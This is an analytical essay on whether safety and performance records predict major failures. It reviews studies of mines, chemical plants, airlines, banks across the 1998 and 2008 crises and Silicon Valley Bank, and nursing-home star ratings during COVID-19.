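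The follow-up covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, overlapping with the earlier study in both years and mines. It again found that lesser events predicted deaths, but the odds ratios were only 1.02 to 1.04 per event. Disabling injuries, previously the strongest predictor, no longer had a significant effect, while the two kinds of injury that had dropped out earlier now did. This may be partly because Yorio and colleagues entered one kind of event at a time in the follow-up. Still, injury counts are not a firm basis for ranking mines if the kind of injury that predicts deaths changes with the years studied.

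The follow-up also tested whether deaths predict later near misses. In the year after a death, a mine reported 67 per cent more near misses than would otherwise be expected, and Yorio and colleagues infer that workers became much more likely to report them. A high near-miss count can therefore mean that a mine is dangerous, or that a recent death has made workers more careful about reporting.

Both mine studies counted a year as fatal whether one miner died or many. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29, therefore counts the same as an accident in which a truck crushed one worker. Most of the fatal events killed only one person, so the studies show that lesser events weakly predict deaths but can't show that those events predict disasters.

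### Chemical plants

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues came closer to studying disasters in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (2007). American plants that store more than a set amount of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals must report their serious accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency, while a different agency collects workplace injury figures. Elliott and colleagues matched the two sets of records by name and address for 1,086 plants, covering 1996 to 2000.

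At 53 of these plants, a chemical accident had killed someone, forced people to evacuate or shelter, harmed the environment or caused at least $100,000 of damage. These plants averaged 2.62 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, 24 per cent fewer than the 3.46 at the other plants, and the difference was statistically significant. Taken alone, this difference looks like evidence for the reversal hypothesis.

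The explanation is more ordinary. Poultry processors have high injury rates, but they hold modest amounts of dangerous chemicals. Petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more that can explode. Elliott and colleagues measured the danger on each site by comparing its stock of each chemical with the amount that triggers the duty to report:

$$\text{total hazard} = \sum_j \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{largest stock of chemical } j}{\text{reporting threshold for chemical } j}\right)$$

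A plant that holds exactly the threshold amount of one chemical scores 0, and each doubling of that amount adds 1. The thresholds are lower for more dangerous substances. Across the matched plants, the correlation between this score and the injury rate was −0.437.

An invented example shows how this can produce a misleading result. Suppose there are 1,000 poultry plants with an injury rate of 8, of which 1 per cent have a major accident, and 1,000 petrochemical plants with an injury rate of 2, of which 6 per cent do. Within each industry, injury rates are unrelated to major accidents. Yet the 70 plants that have major accidents average about 2.9 injuries, against about 5.1 for the other 1,930. Their rate is 44 per cent lower only because most of them are petrochemical plants. The same kind of confounding can also hide a real tendency for careless plants to have more injuries and more major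 accidents.

Once Elliott and colleagues adjusted for total hazard, no significant relationship remained. For major accidents, the p-value was .091 and there was no consistent trend. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below .05. For chemical accidents that injured someone, which had happened at 95 plants, it was .14. Plants with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers seemed more likely to have such accidents, and the pattern also appeared in separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers, but none of these results was significant.

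Only 53 plants in the data had major accidents, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Elliott and colleagues compared injuries and accidents over the same five years, so some plants may have improved their injury rates in response to an accident. That would hide a link between earlier carelessness and the accident. The mine studies avoided this problem by using the previous year's record.

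The limited evidence suggests that a very bad injury record may be more informative about the risk of major accidents than a good one. Elliott and colleagues found no support for the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of major accidents, and limited support for treating a high rate as a warning. This is plausible because a plant where one worker in ten is injured every year probably has trouble with basic discipline, which affects everything it does. But a plant can reach a low rate by being careful, by hiding injuries or by employing few people in dangerous jobs.

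### Airlines

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang made the equivalent comparison for airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Their measure of danger is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of flights. $V$ is the sum, over all flights, of the share of passengers who died, so a crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 and one that kills a fifth adds 0.2. The number of people on board therefore doesn't affect how much a crash counts. For the long-established national carriers between 1987 and 1996, $V$ was 6.63 over 44.7 million flights, which puts a passenger's chance of dying at one in about 6.5 million per flight.

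Barnett and Wang then compared $Q$ with the rates of lesser events at the major American airlines, those with revenues above $1 billion, from January 1990 to March 1996. All the correlations were negative:

| Type of event without deaths | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

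Airlines with more lesser events had lower death risks, and the relationship became more negative as the events became more serious, which is the opposite of what the triangle implies. Barnett (1997) had already noted in *World Aviation Safety Data* that the indicator gets worse as one removes the minor events. The trend over time looks similar. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at American airlines while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level.

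But very few airlines were that large at the time. With ten carriers, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, and a correlation of −0.34 would be significant only with about 34 or more. The four correlations aren't independent evidence, since they overlap and all use the same handful of crashes.

There is a deeper problem, which a perfect safety indicator would share. Suppose that the average airline could expect one fatal crash over some period, and that airlines' true rates varied around this with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that some were considerably safer than others. Crashes happen partly by chance, and for rare independent events the variance due to chance equals the expected number, here 1. The correlation between an airline's true risk and the number of crashes it actually had would be

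$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 1}} \approx 0.29$$

Even if an inspector knew the exact risk at every airline, those risks would have a correlation of only about 0.29 with the crashes. Across ten airlines, the correlation could easily be negative by chance.

Barnett and Wang give an example of how much luck can affect an airline's safety record. USAir's death risk in 1987–1996 was about five times that of the other national carriers, but even if all the carriers had been equally safe, there would have been an 11 per cent chance of one having a record this bad. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. Over the next three years, USAir and the newer airlines, which had both had high death risks, had no passenger deaths. American Airlines, previously the largest carrier without a fatal domestic accident, had one. Since past crashes were a poor guide to future crashes,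 it would be surprising to find a detectable relationship between crashes and minor incidents in the same data.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used a longer run of data, from 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986, and found reason to expect the opposite relationship. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's profit margin was associated with about 7 per cent fewer accidents the following year. The estimated effect on fatal accidents alone was larger but less precise. Among smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was also associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. Rose did not test whether incidents predict fatal crashes, but if financial trouble increases incidents, accidents and fatal crashes alike, they should tend to rise together.

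Among the largest airlines, however, higher profits went with *more* reported incidents, and Barnett and Wang's carriers were all large. Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a higher share of their incidents. If profitable airlines can afford better reporting, that would help explain why the correlations were negative.

Rose also tested whether profits and safety were linked because good managers are good at both making money and avoiding accidents. Comparing each airline with itself over time removes any lasting difference in management quality, and the link became stronger. An airline's safety therefore varied with its finances from year to year, which gives an overseer a reason to check last year's accounts even when the airline has an excellent long-term record.

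### Why the results differ

Differences in exposure explain much of the relationship between small and large accidents. Mines, chemical plants and airlines vary in how much danger they face, however well they are run. This made the relationship positive in the mines, where large sites had more accidents of every kind, and negative among the chemical plants, where the most hazardous sites had the fewest injuries. Flying conditions have a similar effect on airlines' records. For domestic jet flights between 1987 and 1996, Barnett and Wang put the risk of death at one in 8 million in rich democracies and one in 500,000 in developing countries. On routes between the two groups of countries, airlines from both had the same risk, about one in 600,000. Someone comparing only overall records would have credited the airlines from rich democracies with a skill advantage that did not appear when both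 groups flew the same routes.

The causes of small and large accidents also overlap more in some industries than in others. In Moore and colleagues' list of causes for the mines, machinery and powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, accounted for 48 per cent of deaths, 39 per cent of permanently disabling injuries and 21 per cent of injuries that led to lost working days. The same truck can crush a foot or kill someone, so it makes sense that disabling injuries were the best predictor of death in the first mine study. Handling materials was the largest cause of injuries of every kind but was not among the ten main causes of death, since the causes of a sprained back have little in common with those of a roof collapse. Dust explosions caused 9 per cent of deaths and appeared among the near misses, but they were not among the ten main causes of any kind of non-fatal injury.

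This fits the conclusion that Yorio and colleagues cite from Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of about 23,000 serious accidents. Small accidents can reveal the causes of large ones, but only within the same type of hazard. A minor chlorine leak can help explain how a major one might happen, whether or not it injures anyone, while a fall from a ladder can only help explain other falls. On this view, both those who believe in the triangle and those who reject it altogether have made the mistake of grouping different hazards together.

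Differences in how honestly injuries are reported can reverse the relationship between recorded injuries and deaths. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) reports that American states with low recorded injury rates among construction workers tend to have high death rates, and vice versa. The states with low injury rates and high death rates were more often in the South and tended to have lower wages, weaker unions and lower compensation for injured workers. CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* explains that the injury figures come from employers' reports, while the death figures come from a census. A company can fail to record a broken finger, and a worker who would get little compensation may not insist, but a death is hard to hide. The pattern doesn't prove that under-reporting is the cause, since states also differ in what they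 build and how, but it is hard to believe that construction in those states really caused fewer injuries and more deaths.

Airline incident counts can also be unreliable. Rose found that international flights had about 35 per cent more accidents than domestic ones, other things being equal, but only 1 to 5 per cent as many reported incidents. Rose thinks this is at least partly because American regulators were less likely to hear about incidents abroad. Yorio and colleagues cite construction research that linked efforts to push already low injury numbers towards zero with a greater likelihood of deaths, possibly because people learned to hide risks.

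Even routine injuries are rare enough that their rates are hard to measure precisely. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 people work in a year. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and found that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in TRIR was random. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. A company with one such injury in 200,000 hours has a recorded rate of 1.0, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. Measuring a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 takes about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

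They also found no association between injury rates and deaths, and concluded that the two occur for different reasons. Ten companies are too few to establish that, just as ten airlines are. The mine studies, which covered thousands of sites, did detect a relationship, but it was too small to show up in a sample of ten. The finding about random variation in injury rates is stronger. A client who chooses a contractor with a rate of 0.8 last year over one with a rate of 1.4 may be responding only to chance, even if careful contractors do have fewer deaths.

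### Known hazards

People in these industries already knew what the serious dangers were. Miners know that roofs fall, and the law requires mines to report certain events even when nobody is hurt. The chemical plants were in the data because they held substances on an official list, and they had to work out in advance the effects of a worst-case release. The studies therefore test whether a record on mild harms predicts a record on severe ones, but not whether it predicts how an institution handles novel ones.

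A new danger should be harder to predict from the same records. The best predictor in the first mine study worked at least partly because the same trucks and machines were involved in both small and large accidents. A danger that an institution has never faced shares few such specific causes with its everyday harms, so only broader influences, such as money, honest reporting and managers' attention, could still connect them. Rose's results suggest that money, at least, affects safety generally. But in the chemical plants, where small and large accidents had fewer causes in common than in the mines, the broader influences were too weak for Elliott and colleagues to detect with any confidence.

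## Banks: which records foretold losses in the 2007–2009 crisis

A financial crisis is a cleaner test than most of the accident studies. Mine deaths and air crashes are so rare that chance hides many real differences between operators, but every bank with traded shares has a measurable loss. The crisis of 2007–2009 hit many banks within months, after investors and examiners had recorded each one's performance for years. The danger was also less familiar than a roof fall in a mine, since investors lost heavily on securities that bankers had designed to carry very little risk.

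Banks entered the crisis with very different holdings and debts, which weakens the test. A bank could come through well because its managers were skilful or because its business happened to be in areas the crisis affected less.

### What the 1998 crisis foretold

On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, lost 44 per cent of its capital that month. Robert Rubin, then Treasury Secretary, called the turmoil the worst financial crisis in 50 years. In *This Time Is the Same* (2011), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz asked whether the banks that suffered in 1998 suffered again in the 2007–2009 crisis.

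"This Time Is the Same" considers three ways a bank's performance in one crisis might relate to its performance in the next. Under the learning hypothesis, a bad record forces reform, so a bank that has a terrible crisis becomes more cautious and does better in the next one. Under the business-model hypothesis, a bank does badly because of how it makes money, and since that doesn't change, it is likely to do badly again. Under the third, every crisis is unique, so the earlier one is no guide. Executives tended to favour the first. The head of Lehman Brothers said in March 2008 that the firm had "learned a ton" in 1998, and Lehman went bankrupt that September.

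The sample was 347 American banks and similar firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006. For each one, Fahlenbrach and colleagues measured the share-price return from 3 August 1998 to that year's lowest point, which averaged −26 per cent, and the annualised return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −31 per cent. They then estimated

$$R_{2007\text{–}08} = a + b\,R_{1998}$$

If banks had learned from 1998, $b$ would be negative. If their business models had persisted, it would be positive, and if each crisis was unique, it would be zero. The estimate was about 0.66, so each extra percentage point that a bank lost in 1998 was associated with a further 0.66 percentage points of annualised loss in the later crisis. This implies that a bank that lost 40 per cent in 1998, instead of the average 26, would lose about 9 points more per year in the later crisis.

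The relationship held after adjustment for size, earlier returns and leverage (a bank's assets relative to its shareholders' equity). After adjustment, a 1998 return one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower was associated with a later return 6.1 points lower. Leverage one standard deviation higher was associated with a later return 7.0 points lower, so the nine-year-old record was nearly as predictive as current leverage.

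The 1998 record also predicted failure. Twenty-six of the banks, or 7.5 per cent, had failed by the end of 2009, counting forced delistings and sales at a discount. Banks with a 1998 return one standard deviation worse were 5 percentage points more likely to fail. That is a large increase, but about seven in eight such banks would still survive.

Most of the predictive power came from the banks that did worst in 1998. Banks in the bottom fifth that year did about 23 points worse per year in the later crisis than banks in the top fifth, while the differences among the other groups were not significant. Performance in 1998 also predicted performance in the later crisis only for banks of above-median size. Smaller and larger banks had lost almost exactly the same on average in 1998, so lighter losses among small banks that year do not explain the difference.

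Even so, more than half of the roughly 116 banks that did badly in 1998 avoided the bottom third in 2007–2009. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found 51 banks in the bottom third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The link between banks' performance in the two crises also depends somewhat on extreme cases. With a method less sensitive to them, it was significant only at the 12 per cent level across all banks.

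In 2006, the 51 repeat sufferers relied more than other banks on short-term debt, which is dangerous in a crisis because lenders can refuse to renew it. Debt due within a year made up 18 per cent of their liabilities, compared with 8.5 per cent at other banks, and customer deposits made up 65 per cent, compared with 79 per cent. They also had about 30 per cent more leverage, and their assets had grown 70 per cent faster over the previous three years. The same differences had existed before 1998.

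Growth and short-term funding only partly explain why how banks fared in the earlier crisis predicted how they fared in the later one. Adjusting for growth weakened the relationship by about a quarter, and adjusting for short-term funding left it unchanged. Something else about the banks persisted, and it was apparently not the chief executive, since the relationship was equally strong whether or not the same person was in charge both times.

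Fahlenbrach and colleagues concede that some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought assets that seemed safer but then collapsed. The funding and growth figures suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. A bank that had learned to fear a sudden loss of credit would presumably have borrowed less overnight money.

This is strong evidence that a bank's record can predict its later losses, but the record comes from an earlier crisis that was very similar. Both crises involved forced sales, vanishing credit and a rush into government bonds, so 1998 tested banks on a smaller scale for the conditions of 2008. Someone assessing how an institution would handle an unprecedented danger has no comparable test to use.

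### Records from calm years

Fahlenbrach and colleagues also replaced the 1998 returns with returns over 50 calm trading days from August 1997, and these did not predict how banks did in the crisis. The 1998 returns also did not predict how banks did in the calm period from July 2005 to December 2006, so some banks' fragility did not show in their returns in ordinary times.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared large banks across the world and found that those with the highest share returns in 2006 suffered the largest losses in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found the same among their American banks. This is the clearest case so far of a good record predicting a bad outcome, though complacency is not necessarily the cause.

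An invented example shows why. Suppose a bank takes a risk that earns an extra 2 per cent in most years but costs 40 per cent in a bad year, which comes with a probability of 5 per cent. On average the bank loses slightly, because

$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 40 = -0.1$$

Yet the bank has a 60 per cent chance ($0.95^{10}$) of beating an otherwise identical rival ten years in a row. Its record over those years looks like skill, but much of the profit is compensation for a risk that has not yet caused a loss. A plant that skips maintenance to save money could show impressive profits in the same way.

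Conventional measures of good management were no better at predicting losses. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, which investors would have called better governed, generally fared worse. Beltratti and Stulz think this is most likely because those banks took more of the risks that the market had rewarded before the crisis. The banks that did well had more capital, more deposits and less fragile funding. Beltratti and Stulz found no systematic evidence that stronger regulation helped, although banks lost less in countries that restricted their activities more tightly, possibly because the rules kept them out of businesses that later collapsed.

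### Risk managers

A bank's record of controlling risk is a more promising predictor of losses than its earnings record. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk controls of 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. Four of the score's six components concerned the chief risk officer. They measured whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

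Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 per cent less tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli defined as the average loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. They advise caution about the size of these effects because banks differ in unmeasured ways. High scorers also appeared at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the largest banks holding a disproportionate share.

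Two further results bear on whether the score measures skill. Using data from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and found lower tail risk after its score had risen. A fixed difference in culture between cautious and reckless banks can't explain that, but a bank that becomes more cautious might both hire a powerful risk officer and cut its risks. The second result is further evidence against the idea that a bad crisis forces reform. Scores rose across the industry after 1999, but the banks hit hardest in 1998 did not improve more than the rest, and their scores remained lower in the following years.

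The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a sharper test of whether risk oversight reduces bank risk. It required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and with banks just below the size limits. Risk fell throughout the industry, but neither the committees nor the officers caused any detectable reduction. One comparison gave weak evidence that risk officers increased risk.

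The two findings are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power risk managers had, while the law required only that banks have them and that they meet certain conditions. A bank that chooses to pay its risk officer well probably has managers who listen to bad news. Once banks must appoint a risk officer, outsiders can learn very little from the appointment. There was also no crash like that of 2008 in the years after the law, so there is no evidence from those years of how the new officers would perform in one.

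### Examiners' ratings

American examiners give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay customers cash when they want it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as changes in interest rates. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners see internal documents that investors don't, so their ratings should be among the best routine records in any industry.

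*The contribution of on-site examination ratings to an empirical model of bank failures* reports that a bank's overall examination rating and some of its components helped explain which banks failed and when. A downgrade raised the risk of failure more if the bank's rating was already weak. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), by the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, reports that supervisors anticipate most failures with high accuracy.

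Part of that accuracy is circular, however, because supervisors both rate banks and usually decide when they fail. Correia and colleagues also show that most failures happen when supervisors close a bank, based on losses that they have often made it recognise. Ratings are also most useful late, since they identify banks likely to fail within a year, by which time the trouble has usually begun.

Outsiders can predict bank failures well without any ratings. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Failing Banks*, studied most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found failures highly predictable from published accounts. Failing banks had rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding other than ordinary deposits. In an earlier summary of more than 5,000 failures, *Why Do Banks Fail?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), they also found that the trouble often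 followed a decade of rapid growth. The 1863–2024 data include the pandemic and the bank failures of 2023, but these account for only a handful of cases, so the long-run pattern is weak evidence of whether the same warnings worked in those two shocks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the inspector general of the American central bank, gives its ratings for the preceding years. Four of them are the most relevant:

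| Date of report | Overall | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Over roughly the same period, the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates then rose from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December. As rates began to rise, the bank removed its protection against higher rates, expecting them to fall again. By the end of the year, unrecorded losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had reached $15.2 billion, against total equity of $15.5 billion. Ninety-four per cent of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next day they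 asked for $100 billion more.

Judged as a one-year forecast, the August 2022 downgrade of Silicon Valley Bank could count as a partial success, since the bank collapsed seven months later. But examiners had downgraded it mainly for weak governance. They still rated its liquidity and sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory, though these were the areas most closely related to its collapse.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the central bank's own review, describes letters from 2019 onwards in which examiners criticised the bank's risk management but rated its management satisfactory. They kept the rating up because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses, which the review calls "a backward-looking perspective".

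The bank's good record also made its ratings harder to correct. Because liquidity had the top rating, guidelines called for only a light check, and one examiner would typically cover several subjects. When a larger team did a proper review in late 2021, it found basic weaknesses in every area it covered. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the rating the bank had earned as a smaller firm, with $50 billion in assets, set the new team's default view of it at $200 billion and made downgrades harder. The team was reluctant to reverse a favourable rating only months old, and spent much of the next year gathering evidence.

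Investigators studied this one failure with hindsight, so it isn't evidence of how often satisfactory ratings are wrong. But it shows one way a reversal can arise in the overseer, even if the operator never becomes complacent.

### Skill or exposure

The bank records that best predicted losses mostly described exposure: how a bank had borrowed, how thin its capital was and how fast it had grown. Bank managers choose most of their exposure, whereas a mine's depends partly on geology. Heavy short-term borrowing is therefore evidence about managers' judgement as well as the bank's risk, and researchers who adjust for it may remove some of the differences in competence they want to measure. The risk-management scores are the best candidate for a measure of skill, but the legal requirement did not reduce risk, so it is unclear whether the controls protected banks or careful banks were simply more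 likely to have them.

A bank's exposure also depends on the kind of crisis. In 2007 and 2008, deposits and government-backed bonds helped protect banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though it would have looked safe by those standards, since it relied on deposits and held bonds with little risk of default. Rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds, and depositors withdrew their money.

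Rapid growth was a more reliable warning. It preceded the losses of 1998 and 2007, many of the bank failures in US history and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, although the immediate dangers differed. A plausible reason is that an institution can expand faster than it can add the staff and controls to manage its business. Growth also makes an old record less relevant, because the institution was smaller and simpler when it earned that record.

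## COVID-19: did highly rated nursing homes and well-prepared countries do better?

By the time COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, American officials had rated about 15,000 nursing homes, and researchers had scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The nursing homes are in one respect a better test than the banks, which had largely chosen their own exposure. Nursing homes did not choose how much virus was circulating nearby, so researchers can adjust for that without also removing differences in competence.

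Nursing homes fight infections all the time, but COVID-19 travelled through the air, spread from people who had no symptoms and was especially deadly to frail old people, many of whom shared rooms and needed hours of close care. *Nursing home quality, COVID-19 deaths, and excess mortality* (Cronin and Evans, 2022) estimates that about 9,200 of every 100,000 American nursing-home residents died with COVID-19 in 2020, roughly 108 times the rate in the rest of the population. Because this new hazard was so similar to the ones nursing homes already handled, skill with everyday hazards should have helped here if it carries over at all.

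### What the stars measure

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs America's main public health-insurance programmes, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. Health inspections carry the most weight in the overall rating. The rest comes from the number of staff per resident and from quality measures, which include routine harms such as falls and bedsores. In ordinary times, homes with more stars had fewer hospital admissions and lower death rates, according to earlier research cited by Cronin and Evans.

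Star ratings also correlate with a home's size and who lives there. In 2020 the average one-star home had 123 beds, compared with 89 in the average five-star home. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, covered 69 per cent of residents in one-star homes and 49 per cent in five-star homes. Black residents made up 27 per cent of the total in one-star homes and 8 per cent in five-star homes. Larger homes have more people going in and out, and many homes with a high share of Black residents were in places where the virus spread early. A simple comparison would therefore make five-star homes look better even if their staff were no better at controlling infection.

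### Whether the virus got in

Abrams, Loomer and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of U.S. Nursing Homes with COVID-19 Cases*, compared the ratings of 9,395 homes in 30 states with the cases that state health departments had reported by 11 May 2020. A case had been reported in 30.5 per cent of one-star homes and 30.9 per cent of five-star homes. Size and location mattered far more. The odds of a case were 6.5 times as high in homes with more than 150 beds as in homes with fewer than 50, and 3.2 times as high in urban homes as in rural ones.

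Abrams and colleagues also checked whether inspectors had previously cited a home for poor infection control. This should have been the most relevant part of the record, but it made almost no difference (the odds ratio was 0.99). These citations may have been too common to distinguish between homes, since 45 per cent had one. The state reports were also incomplete. New York, for example, named only the 86 homes with at least five deaths, although officials acknowledged that more than 300 had cases. Omissions like these could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

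Cronin and Evans had better data, because from May 2020 the federal government required every home to report its cases and deaths each week. By 13 September, 68 per cent of one-star homes had had at least one infected resident, compared with 56 per cent of five-star homes. This 12-point gap shrank to half a point when they adjusted for each home's size, residents, local infection rate and state, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

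Good staffing, which raises a nursing home's star rating, seems to have made COVID-19 outbreaks more likely but less deadly. Konetzka, White and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of long-term care facility characteristics associated with COVID-19 outcomes* and found that homes with more staff members were more likely to have an outbreak. Staff probably brought the virus in without knowing it. Among homes that already had cases, those with higher staffing tended to have fewer deaths.

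### What happened once it was inside

Cronin and Evans did find a link between stars and what happened next. Among homes with at least one infected resident, five-star homes had about 15 per cent fewer resident cases than one-star homes by mid-September, or 3.7 fewer per 100 beds. They also had fewer deaths from COVID-19. The statistical model, fitted to 14,905 homes, gives the ratio of expected deaths as

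$$\frac{\text{deaths in a five-star home}}{\text{deaths in a similar one-star home}} = e^{-0.154} \approx 0.86$$

Cronin and Evans describe this as 15 per cent fewer deaths, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 23 per cent.

People often quote a larger figure from Cronin and Evans's earlier working paper, *Nursing Home Quality, COVID-19 Deaths, and Excess Mortality* (2020), which reported 24 per cent fewer COVID-19 deaths by the same date. The working paper compared homes by inspection rating alone, while the published article uses the overall rating. This change does not by itself explain the lower published figure, because the inspection rating gives very similar results in the published article. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the revised analysis.

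Five-star homes did better partly for ordinary reasons. They were 11 percentage points less likely to run short of nurses that summer and 12 points less likely to run short of care aides, and they were more likely to test residents who had no symptoms. But shortages of staff and protective equipment together explain only about a tenth of the difference in deaths. Five-star homes also had fewer deaths than one-star homes with the same number of cases, so their staff may have cared for infected residents better.

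Abrams and colleagues had found no link between star ratings and the size of outbreaks, which seems to contradict this. Differences in how states reported cases may explain why. Some states counted infected staff together with infected residents, and Cronin and Evans found that highly rated homes did not limit the spread among staff. Combined counts would therefore make any benefit to residents look smaller.

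After 13 September 2020, however, five-star and one-star homes had almost exactly the same COVID-19 death rates, after adjusting for their other differences. Das Gupta, Kelekar and colleagues found a similar decline in *Interpreting COVID-19 deaths among nursing home residents in the US* (2021), which followed 12,415 homes from June 2020 to January 2021 and used star ratings from before the pandemic. At first, each extra star slightly raised the odds that a home was in the group at no risk of a death, but this effect shrank every month, at a rate that would have brought it to zero in about five months. They used the same federal data as Cronin and Evans, so the two results are not independent.

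This has two possible explanations with opposite implications, and the data do not show which is right. Poorly rated homes may have caught up as everyone learned how the virus spread. In that case a good record helped in the first months, when nobody had reliable instructions and transfer would be most valuable. Alternatively, the highly rated homes may have got worse. Das Gupta and colleagues suspect that prolonged staff shortages wore them down until they resembled the others, which would mean that their competence depended on having enough staff and did not last through a long crisis.

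### Deaths from other causes

Residents of five-star homes were *more* likely than residents of one-star homes to die of causes other than COVID-19. The table compares Cronin and Evans's estimates for five-star homes with those for otherwise similar one-star homes, counting from January 2020.

| Cause of death | By 13 September 2020 | By 25 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 15% fewer | 7% fewer |
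| Other causes | 11% more | 15% more |
| All causes | 5% more (not significant) | 8% more |

For a home with average numbers of deaths, the April figures amount to about 0.6 fewer deaths from COVID-19 and 3.4 more from other causes.

Cronin and Evans think isolation is the most likely explanation. In March 2020 the federal agency told homes to turn away visitors and cancel shared meals and group activities. In a national survey, the share of residents who had visitors at least three times a week fell from 56 to 5 per cent, and the share who ate with others fell from 69 to 13 per cent. Researchers in Connecticut found that residents who never caught the virus lost a lot of weight and developed more severe bedsores. If the best-rated homes applied the rules most strictly, their residents would have suffered most from them.

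If homes had instead disguised COVID-19 deaths to protect their reputations, deaths attributed to other causes should have jumped during each wave of infection, but they did not. The working paper also examined roughly 700 homes in counties with no COVID-19 deaths, where there was nothing to disguise, and found 35 per cent more deaths in the highest-rated homes than in the lowest-rated ones. Poorly rated homes may also have had fewer later deaths because the virus had already killed their frailest residents. That could explain the gap in deaths from other causes, but it could not by itself make total deaths higher in the five-star homes.

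The extra deaths are well documented, but their cause is partly a guess because other explanations are harder to dismiss. The main model adjusts for the number of beds in a home but not for how many were occupied, so fuller homes would show more deaths. It also adjusts for the share of residents under 65, which was 28 per cent in one-star homes and 16 per cent in five-star homes, but this does not distinguish a resident of 70 from one of 95. Cronin and Evans also had no direct data on how strictly each home isolated people.

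If the guess is right, much of a star rating reflects how reliably a home does what its overseer asks. That habit carried over to the pandemic. Even in June 2021, five-star homes had vaccinated 5.6 percentage points more of their residents and 8.3 points more of their staff than comparable one-star homes. But obedience saves lives only if the instructions are good, and an overseer facing a new danger has had little chance to learn which ones are. In 2020 the instructions, the weekly reports and the newspapers all focused on COVID-19. Cronin and Evans conclude that the best homes "hit their marks" on the outcome everyone was watching. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same pattern when an employer rewards only one of two competing tasks.

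### How the other studies compare

Most studies found less of a link between ratings and outcomes than Cronin and Evans did. Konetzka and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, of which 16 tested the overall star rating. The great majority of those 16 found no meaningful link with COVID-19 cases or deaths. The strongest and most consistent predictors were the amount of virus circulating locally and the size of the home. Konetzka and colleagues suggest that the ratings failed to predict outcomes because the virus was a new problem that required a lot of adaptation.

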